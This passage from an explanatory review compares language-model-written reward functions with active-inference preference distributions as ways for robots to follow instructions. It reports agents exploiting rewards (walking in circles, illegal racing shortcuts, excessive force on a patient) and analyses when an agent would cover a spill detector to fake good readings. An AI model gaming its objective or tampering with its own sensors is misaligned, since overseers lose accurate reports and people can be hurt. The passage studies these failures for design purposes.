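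In a separate test, the researchers replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. They showed 20 people videos of the resulting agent and of the agent trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the agent shaped by comments, although it ran slightly slower. The fitness function apparently left out part of what people want from a running humanoid.

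Ma, Liang and colleagues also found that Eureka could improve rewards that people had started. They suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. The household robot's owner is in a similar position, since anyone can see that noise matters but few people could choose between 0.6 and 0.9.

### Code that runs and trains the wrong behaviour

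A generated reward function can pass every check on its code and still fail to teach an agent the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares Eureka with its successors. It describes one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. All eight reward functions ran and returned valid numbers. The agent trained on the best one succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the agent trained on the worst never succeeded.

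The researchers also tried a stricter check of whether each reward scored an expert demonstration above random movements. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, even though they included rewards for tasks that existing methods had not fully solved. A reward can pass this check and still score some other behaviour above the demonstration.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid puzzles and found two common kinds of error. Sometimes the model misunderstood the environment, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Other times it gave small rewards at every step that added up to more than the reward for finishing, an error they call reward flooding.

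The DoorKey puzzle requires an agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A generated reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, which looks reasonable because the agent must move to reach the door. The trained agent walked in circles to collect this reward and solved the puzzle only about 5 per cent of the time.

For example, suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, an episode can last up to 640 steps, and three moves in four are forward. The training method discounts a reward by 1 per cent for each step of delay. An agent that reaches the goal in 40 steps collects about 0.50 for walking and 0.67 for the goal, or 1.17 in total. An agent that circles until time runs out collects 1.50. The two totals would be equal if the reward for each forward step were about 0.013, so a reward of 0.01 would have made reaching the goal the better option.

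The translation error is that the reward treats walking, which is only a means to the goal, as valuable in itself and without limit. Rewarding the agent once for picking up the key instead would remove the incentive to circle. The same error could occur in active inference, because the agent adds up log-preferences over the steps of a plan. If the translator gave the agent a preference for seeing itself move, it could also prefer circling to finishing.

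None of these studies measures how often generated rewards go wrong in this way across tasks, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a partial indication. Two of its researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents. They judged that the agent had largely or fully completed the task in 75 clips, and that it had done so in a clearly unnatural way in 11 of those (15 per cent). They had chosen the clips to cover a range of scores, so the proportion in ordinary use could be quite different.

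### How far feedback repairs a reward

Wang and colleagues tested whether feedback from training could fix such errors. After a short trial run, a program compared the agent's reward with its success rate. If the reward was high and the success rate was low, the program sent the language model a warning that the agent might be exploiting the reward, and the model revised its code. The table shows how often the final agents succeeded, averaged over ten runs. The agents in the second column received only the puzzle's own reward for finishing.

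| Puzzle | No added reward | One attempt | Up to three revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, large | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped on all five puzzles, by a large margin on the first two. On LavaGap and FourRooms, though, the agents did best with no generated reward, and revision recovered only part of the performance lost by adding one.

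The revision prompt also contained a list of common mistakes, and much of the benefit came from this general advice rather than from what happened in the trial run. When the researchers removed both the list and the warnings and gave the model only its scores, success fell to 68.6 per cent on DoorKey, not far above the result of a single attempt, and to 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor, well below the result of a single attempt. With the list but no warnings, success was 87.6 per cent on DoorKey and 70.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, and the remaining gap to the full method could be due to chance.

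A designer can provide that advice before training, so the researchers put the list of mistakes and a complete description of the environment's interface into the first prompt. They tested three language models on the same two puzzles.

| Language model | DoorKey, first attempt | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
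| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

First attempts were now much better, and none of the six changes after revision was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Revision may still sometimes help, since Claude Opus 5 reached almost 100 per cent on both puzzles, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

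*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a similar pattern on ten robot-arm tasks. It compared writing 16 reward functions at once with spreading them over several rounds of feedback. The number of rounds made little difference on seven tasks, but on the three harder tasks, a single round without feedback did worst.

They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the one the benchmark's designers had written. Across the 40 combinations of four methods and ten tasks, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in one and rose significantly in ten. Rewards closer to the designers' did not produce better agents. Feedback can therefore improve an agent's score without bringing its reward closer to the designers' reward.

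### Changes in wording

If a translator works well, two descriptions of the same task should produce the same behaviour. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tested language-model systems that formulate a whole learning problem, including its reward, from a description. Given a deliberately vague description of a task for a humanoid robot, the study's own system succeeded in eight of ten trials, Codex in seven, Gemini 3 in three, and GPT-5.2 and Claude in none. Codex did substantially better with the vague description than with a detailed one.

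*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and assign rewards directly, without writing code. It pairs 2,390 recordings of robots with 21,673 paraphrased instructions. Some models rated the same recording as a failure under one wording of the instruction and a success under another. Stronger general-purpose models still had this problem, but smaller models trained specifically to score robots were much more consistent.

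Other changes of wording hardly matter. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model wrote penalties for unsafe behaviour, and telling it that it was an expert programmer made only a marginal difference. This is reassuring because that statement contains no information about the task.

The same kind of test would be easy to run on a translator that writes preferences. A designer could paraphrase "Tidy the room quietly" twenty times, translate each version into a preference vector and check whether the robot chooses the same plan with each. If it doesn't, the person should probably choose between the plans. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since none of the paraphrases would mention the vase.

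A demonstration can sometimes supply a detail missing from a command, which paraphrasing cannot do. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person tells a robot "Stay away" without naming an object and shows it a path. A language model compares that path with the shortest one. If the person's path bends away from a table, the model can rewrite the command as "Stay away from the table" before the robot learns a reward. The researchers also instruct the model to list every reading of the command that fits.

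### When nobody can supply the score

Most everyday requests have no fitness function. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, deliberately worked without one. They gave GPT-4o a vague instruction to win a racing game while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. Another model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents in pairs using video and driving data, and chose the best. A person then commented on that agent's driving, and GPT-4o used the comments in the next round.

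The researchers measured how long each final agent spent in collisions and off the track. An agent counted as valid if it did no worse on either measure than agents trained on an expert-designed reward. All ten runs with a person's comments produced a valid agent, compared with three out of ten when a language model wrote the comments. The researchers also saw some agents gain places by taking illegal shortcuts.

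GPT-4.1 chose the best agent in both versions, so the difference must come from the comments. When it compared two drivers, its choice matched people's 74 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. A model can evidently be good at picking the better driver without being able to identify that driver's faults.

A language model can also write the measure of success. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, built a system that derives its own measures from a description of the task. It matched or beat Eureka, but the average reward function it generated failed, so it needed several runs to find a good one. A language model that leaves something out of the reward, such as the vase, may also leave it out of the measure.

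*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that a model judging only images of the agent and some data on its state could guide the search well. A method using this judge outranked all but one of the published methods that used the benchmark's own measures. But the judge was least accurate on the best agents, so a search guided by such a judge may stop improving just as the agents become good. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring agents differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people's ratings.

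A measure written by experts can also be wrong. In the same study, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One agent earned at least 75 per cent of the available score on the benchmark's expert-written reward, even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. For a humanoid that walked and crawled, nine of 67 trained agents scored above 75 per cent, and the raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs that scored about as well, one by making the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other by making it rock on the spot.

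Feedback based on the wrong measure can be harmful. Wang and colleagues applied their warning system to simulated running and hopping tasks, where the agent earns reward for speed and no event counts as success. The system therefore recorded a success rate of zero, flagged reward exploitation every time, and led the language model to remove working parts of the reward function. On the hopping task, agents trained this way scored 525, while agents given the same total training with the environment's standard reward scored 882.

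### Which findings extend beyond reward code

Some of these failures are specific to code and to agents that learn by trial and error. Writing preferences as a vector avoids mixing up action numbers in a program, although the entries can still be in the wrong order. A reinforcement learning agent may also fail with a sound reward because it never reaches the goal by chance during training, so designers add rewards for intermediate steps. An active inference agent with a good model can foresee the goal, which reduces the need for these rewards but doesn't remove it. The motion controller in the drawer example also planned with a model and still required a reward for reaching the handle.

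Other failures could occur with any numerical goal. Like the robot that pressed too hard, an active inference agent would have no preference against using painful force on the patient if a translator left its preferences over contact force flat. Models that write no code can also be sensitive to paraphrase. Without a trusted measure of success, a designer cannot tell whether either a reward or a preference vector is right.

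The high success rates are the hardest results to carry over. Eureka could train up to 80 agents in each run and discard all but the best, which is practical for a factory robot that will repeat one task for years. A household robot has to act on a new request within seconds. It could compare the plans from several preference vectors without any training, but it would still need a way to tell which plan the person wanted. The closest comparison is therefore with first attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5's first rewards led to success 58 per cent of the time on one puzzle and 31 per cent on another, and a fuller prompt and a stronger model raised those figures to 91 and 84 per cent.

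## Is a preference distribution easier to get right than a reward function?

A language model could write an agent's goal as either a preference distribution or a reward function, but researchers have tested reward functions much more. They have trained agents on hundreds of generated rewards, while in the proposals closest to active inference, the translation from language to preferences remains mostly untested.

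| Case | What the translator writes | What checks it | How it handles doubt | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verses AI's patent | Vectors in a knowledge graph | The user, who can edit entries | Not specified | Nothing |
| Intent Engine | Constraints in a fixed form | A program | Rejects ambiguous requests | Correct constraints, placement of programs |
| Wen's English-language agent | Value statements | The language model, by ranking plans twice | Confidence stated in words | Nothing yet |
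| PUMA | Nothing, since developers wrote the goal as a phrase | Nothing | Tracks doubt about the client, not the goal | Progress of simulated clients |
| OIST's robot arm | A learned code for a sentence | A loss that compares the code with the plan | One code at a time | Distance from a recorded movement |
| MAPLE | Weights for listed concepts | A person's choices between examples | A distribution over weights | Predicted choices, extra cost |
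| GOOD | Goals as sentences | The user's replies | A probability for each goal | Shopping and household tasks |
| Yu and colleagues' robots | Weights and targets for a reward | The user, who can send corrections | One reward at a time | Success on 17 tasks |
| Eureka | Reward code | A separate score, after training | 16 candidates per round | Performance against experts' rewards |

None of these projects compared an active inference agent's preference vector written by a language model with one set by hand. In the closest work, Torresan et al. and Falcone varied an active inference agent's preferences but wrote every version themselves. Eureka's developers compared a language model with experts, but only at writing reward functions. How far the reward results apply to preferences depends on how similar the two formats are.

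### When a preference is a reward

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* gives the formal link. Suppose each outcome o has a reward R(o). The preferred distribution is then

P(o|C) = exp(β R(o)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The positive number β sets how strongly the agent wants the rewarding outcomes. With rewards of 1 for quiet and 0 for loud, a β of 2.2 gives preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a β of 0.41 gives 0.6 and 0.4.

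Taking logarithms gives ln P(o|C) = β R(o) − ln Z. The pragmatic value of a one-step plan is therefore β times its expected reward, minus ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every one-step plan, an agent that considered only pragmatic value would rank these plans in the same order as a reward maximiser.

The agent's drive to keep its predicted future broad stops mattering as β grows without limit. The paper proves that the plan with the lowest expected free energy then also has the highest expected reward, and the remaining terms only decide between plans that tie on expected reward.

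Even in that limit, the proof guarantees the best action from the standard planner only when it looks one step ahead. Suppose one action takes a robot to either of two rooms at random, and each room has a different button that earns a reward of 1. Another action earns 0.6 for certain. The robot should choose the first action, because it can see which room it is in before it presses a button. But the standard planner scores sequences of actions fixed in advance. Any fixed sequence presses the right button only half the time, so the planner chooses the certain 0.6. Sophisticated inference, a planner that assumes the agent will choose well at each later step, avoids this mistake over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers its current state exactly. A reward that works well in reinforcement learning could therefore produce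 worse behaviour even when it is converted correctly into preferences.

The constant ln Z can also matter when plans end at different times, because it is subtracted once per step. Plans in active inference usually have equal length, so the子traction doesn't affect how they compare. A log-probability is never above zero, so every extra minute of tidying lowers the household robot's score. If the program stopped scoring once the robot switched itself off, switching off immediately would be the best plan. A reward designer can fix this by adding a bonus to each step, but a preference distribution can't include the bonus because its probabilities must sum to one.

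### The same preferences in different planners

Control as inference is an older way to turn rewards into probabilities. As Mazzaglia and colleagues describe it, the designer adds a variable that records whether each step was "optimal" and sets the probability of "optimal" to the exponential of the reward. Rewards must be zero or negative so that this probability doesn't exceed one. The agent then infers which actions it would have taken if every step had been optimal.

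Nuijten and colleagues explain that this can make an agent too optimistic. Because it assumes it will succeed, it gives too much weight to futures in which chance events go its way. Their paper includes a correction from earlier work that removes this bias and produces the cross-entropy planning used in the household example.

The household robot did nothing when the translator wrote "never make any noise" as a probability of zero for loud, because both ways of tidying got an infinite penalty. Uncorrected inference averages the preferred probabilities before taking a logarithm, so a zero no longer rules a plan out. Hand tidying scores 0.66 for tidiness and 0.9 for noise, which multiply to 0.59, while leaving the room alone scores 0.10 and vacuuming scores 0.09. The robot would tidy by hand with probability 0.76 and accept a one-in-ten chance of the noise that the person had forbidden.

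Nuijten and colleagues treat the choice of objective as separate from the choice of preferences, and they attribute what is distinctive about active inference entirely to the objective. The instruction and the list of outcomes are therefore not enough for a translator to predict how the resulting preferences will affect the agent's behaviour. The same is true of rewards, but reinforcement learning has a more settled convention of maximising the expected total reward.

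### The size of the numbers

Multiplying every log-preference by 10 can change what an active inference agent does, because the agent also weighs information gain, which stays the same size. The same scaling of rewards leaves the best policy unchanged for an agent that only maximises reward.

The household robot has a preference of 0.6 for quiet and 0.9 for tidy. These preferences favour the vacuum cleaner by 0.22, but tidying by hand offers 0.41 nats more information, so the robot leans towards tidying by hand. Doubling the log-preferences turns 0.6 into 0.69 and 0.9 into 0.988. This doesn't change the order of the outcomes or the relative importance of noise and mess, but the preferences now favour the vacuum cleaner by 0.45, so the robot leans towards using it. The robot switches at a multiplier of about 1.8. A reward maximiser given the same numbers would choose the vacuum cleaner at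 every scale.

This problem also arises in reinforcement learning, where Mazzaglia and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how to combine rewards with exploration bonuses. They also suggest that a designer may want to reweight the terms of expected free energy, for example by reducing the exploration terms when a task needs no exploration. But a designer can leave an exploration bonus out of a reward-based agent, whereas the usual active inference agent has one by default. Its translator therefore has to get an extra quantity right, and instructions contain almost no information about it. For example, "Tidy the room quietly" doesn't specify how many nats the robot should give up for quiet.

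Writing the goal as probabilities adds a difficulty, because the strength of the agent's preference depends on how finely the designer divides the outcome scale. Suppose a translator assigns 95 per cent of the probability to acceptable outcomes and 5 per cent to unacceptable ones. With two levels of each, as in the processor example, the gap in log-preference is 2.9. If the designer had divided the unacceptable range into ten levels, the gap would be 4.6, and the agent would avoid unacceptable outcomes more strongly. A reward of −1 for anything unacceptable would be the same under either division.

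### Matching a distribution or seeking its peak

Suppose a person says, "I drink tea more often than coffee," and the translator writes 0.7 for tea and 0.3 for coffee. A reward maximiser with the matching rewards would bring tea whenever it could. An agent that minimises risk would prefer to bring tea seven times in ten, for the same reason that an agent in the video service could favour a plan that was sometimes late.

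That might suit someone who likes variety. It would be wrong for someone who always prefers tea but doesn't mind coffee, and the percentages a language model gives could easily describe either person. A reward does not have this ambiguity, because nobody reads a reward of 0.7 as a frequency.

The damage is limited because risk cannot fall below zero. A plan that is certain to produce the preferred outcome has a risk of −ln p, where p is that outcome's preferred probability, so no other plan can beat it by more than that. The limit is 0.36 for a preference of 0.7 and 0.01 for a preference of 0.99. A translator can therefore make matching behave almost like seeking by writing strong preferences. But strong preferences also outweigh the agent's drive to gather information, which is one of the main reasons for choosing active inference.

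### Tampering with the sensor

An agent that prefers a particular observation can get it by manipulating the sensor instead of changing the world, for example by putting a lamp beside a thermometer. Reward-driven agents have the same incentive when their reward depends on a sensor. The strength of the incentive differs slightly between preference distributions and reward functions.

In *The Missing Reward*, Wen imagines a laboratory assistant with a detector that responds when liquid touches the bench. Suppose a translator turns "no spills" into a preferred probability of 0.95 for the reading "no spill". The assistant has a 5 per cent chance of spilling something, and the detector never errs unless the assistant covers it first, in which case it always reads "no spill". Covering it improves the pragmatic value by 0.05 × ln 19, or about 0.15 nats, but loses the 0.20 nats of information that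 a working detector provides about whether there has been a spill. The loss is larger than the gain, so the assistant leaves the detector uncovered.

If someone worried about safety raises the preference to 0.999, covering the detector improves the pragmatic value by 0.35. This outweighs the lost information, so the assistant covers the detector. It starts doing so at a preference of about 0.98. An agent that maximised reward alone would cover the detector at any preference strength, so information gain offers some protection, but it fails for the outcomes that people most want to prevent.

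A preference about the spill itself, which is a hidden state, removes the main incentive to cover the detector, because covering it doesn't make a spill less likely, but a small incentive can remain. For preferences over states, Champion and colleagues give the score as risk plus ambiguity, where ambiguity measures how unpredictable a reading is once the state is known. If the working detector gives a wrong reading 2 per cent of the time, its ambiguity is 0.10 nats. A covered detector reveals nothing, but its ambiguity is zero because it always gives the same reading. If a spill is equally likely either way, covering the detector would therefore score 0.10 nats better. A reward defined on the spill would not create this advantage, although a designer would still need a way to compute it.

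### Wen's case against reward engineering

*The Missing Reward* makes the most direct argument for preferences. In it, Wen responds to David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience. He objects that someone would still have to design a reward for each goal, so people would just be curating rewards instead of data. He adds that many successful robots depend on safeguards outside their reward function, such as collision avoidance and human monitors, and that a fixed reward cannot adapt when people's wishes change.

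Wen's main example is a laboratory assistant that is told to "complete the assay efficiently" (an assay is a chemical test) and notices that the mixture has become acidic. An agent rewarded for speed might pour in concentrated base, which could splash or damage the enzyme. Engineers could add penalties for spills and overheating, but Wen argues that they would have to anticipate every hazard. In his alternative, the assistant prefers to avoid spills and keep the enzyme intact, so it measures the acidity first and then adds the base slowly.

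The comparison gives the second agent information that the first one lacks. The instruction doesn't mention spills or enzymes, but in an appendix Wen gives the assistant five preferences, each with a "confidence weight": 0.95 for keeping corrosive liquids off the bench and the researcher, 0.90 for enzyme activity, 0.85 for finishing within 30 minutes, 0.80 for avoiding waste and 0.75 for keeping a log. A reward function could contain the same five terms, and both agents would ignore toxic fumes if nobody had thought of them.

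The weights also show that writing preferences requires the same judgements as writing a reward. Suppose an agent used 0.95 for avoiding a spill and 0.85 for finishing on time as preferred probabilities, with two outcomes for each preference. The log-odds are 2.94 and 1.73. If the agent ignored information gain, it would accept up to 59 percentage points more risk of a spill to finish on time instead of late. Few laboratories would agree to that, although the two weights look reasonable together.

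Correcting this with probabilities is surprisingly hard. To limit the trade to one percentage point while leaving the deadline at 0.85, the translator would have to set the preferred probability of a spill to about one in 10^75. Even zero would not be enough in code like the pymdp tutorial's, which converts zero to a penalty of 36.84. The agent would still accept 4.7 percentage points of extra spill risk. A reward designer would write something like −100 for a spill and −1 for a late finish. A translator can do the same by writing log-preferences directly, but it is then specifying a reward function.

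Torresan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, writing that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". In their comparison, a hard goal is like a sparse reward, which an agent gets only on success, and a soft goal is like a dense reward, which also gives credit for getting closer. Intermediate targets correspond to reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for progress. They suggest that whether the signal is called a preference or a reward may matter less than how cleverly the agent uses it.

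A language model would probably account for spills without anyone mentioning them, which could save engineers a lot of work. But the same model could also write penalty terms for spills in a reward function, so the saving comes from the language model and not from active inference.

### Beliefs and wants in separate places

A stronger argument is that an active inference agent's errors can be diagnosed. *Active inference* argues that an observer can inspect the agent's beliefs, preferences and predictions separately and reconstruct why it acted. The paper attributes odd behavior to wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect assumptions in the model, and never to the decision rule.

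This kind of inspection would help the owner of a noisy household robot. The robot might vacuum because the translator set its preference for quiet to 0.6 instead of 0.9. Or it might have the right preference but wrongly believe that the vacuum cleaner is quiet more than 65 per cent of the time. The robot would behave the same way in both cases, but the owner could check its arrays to see whether the preference or the belief was wrong. If the owner changed the preference to compensate for a wrong belief, the robot would become too cautious about noise once it learned how noisy the vacuum cleaner is.

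A network trained by reinforcement learning to map camera images directly to actions has no such place to look. The contrast is weaker for reinforcement learning agents that plan with a model, since they also store the model and the reward separately. Dutta and colleagues warn that a sharp division between the two fields "would be misleading". The advantage comes from planning with an explicit model, which a designer can do with either a preference distribution or a reward function.

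The paper's list of causes is also incomplete. In Torresan and colleagues' grid, untried plans could score well because of how risk compares predictions with preferences, not because of a mistake in the preferences or beliefs.

### Exploration that a translator can switch off

The other main attraction is built-in exploration. Dutta and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning usually adds exploration through bonuses or randomness, whereas expected free energy already includes it. *Active inference* demonstrates this in a version of the maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. The agent has two moves but plans only one step ahead, and entering either arm traps it there. Visiting the cue provides one bit of information (0.69 nats) and entering an arm provides none, so an agent that likes cheese and dislikes shocks goes to the cue first.

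The numbers in the preference vector can easily undo this. Suppose someone says, "Get the cheese," and the translator makes cheese the preferred outcome and treats the other three observations, including the shock, as equally acceptable. An arm has a half chance of cheese, so once the translator makes cheese more than four times as probable as each of the others, half the gap in log-preference exceeds 0.69. The agent then runs straight into an arm and gets a shock half the time. If the translator also made the shock as unwanted as the cheese was wanted, the average value of an arm would equal that of the cue, and the agent would visit the cue however strong the two preferences were.

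Even with no term for information, an agent would visit the cue if it planned both moves, could adapt to what it saw and disliked shocks at all, because knowing where the cheese is leads to a better second move. The built-in term is most useful when an agent can't plan far enough ahead to see how information would help. Wen's laboratory example doesn't isolate the term's effect. Of the four plans he lists, the careful one has both the highest information gain and the best score for matching the preferences, so the assistant would choose it even without the term.

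*Active inference* proposes that agents seek information only through modalities in which they have a preference. That would remove the household robot's curiosity about whether the vase would survive the dusting, but it would not make the robot protect the vase. It could also remove useful curiosity. In pymdp's version of the maze, the cue has its own modality with no preference, so an agent that planned one step ahead would no longer have a reason to look at the cue.

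### What survives a language-model translator

A preference distribution looks harder to write than a reward function and somewhat easier to repair. Both require the translator to judge what a person wants and how much of one thing they would give up for another. For a preference distribution, the translator must also get the overall scale right, avoid confusing preference strengths with frequencies, and express very large differences as probabilities. Using a language model as the translator doesn't make any of this easier, and language models have difficulty with preference strengths in either format.

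Beliefs stay separate from preferences if the language model writes only C and the agent's other arrays come from elsewhere. An engineer can then change one preference and see the new plan within seconds, without retraining the agent. In *The Missing Reward*, however, the language model also supplies the agent's model of the world. If it wrongly represented vacuum cleaners as quiet, it might both predict little noise and assign only a weak preference against noise, and each mistake would make the other look reasonable. Inspecting the preference vector would also show that the language model wrote 0.6, but not why. Wen acknowledges that current language models still make significant reasoning errors, and he says his proposal will become more practical as they improve.

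The agent still explores if someone controls the scale of the rewards. One option is that the language model could write relative rewards, such as 100 for avoiding a spill and 1 for punctuality, and the designer could choose β for the particular agent by checking when it pauses to gather information. MAPLE's results offer some support for this division, since language mostly determined the relative importance of the concepts. The designer would have to check β again after changing the sensors or the length of the plans, because both affect how much information gain is available.

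A fairly small experiment could test this. Researchers could give one active inference agent, with a fixed model, three goals for each of a few hundred household instructions: a preference vector set by an expert, a preference vector written by a language model, and a reward written by the same language model and converted with a β chosen in advance. The people who gave the instructions would then choose between the agent's plans without knowing which goal produced each one. Running the planner with and without information gain would show whether a poor plan came from the translation or from the scale of the preferences.
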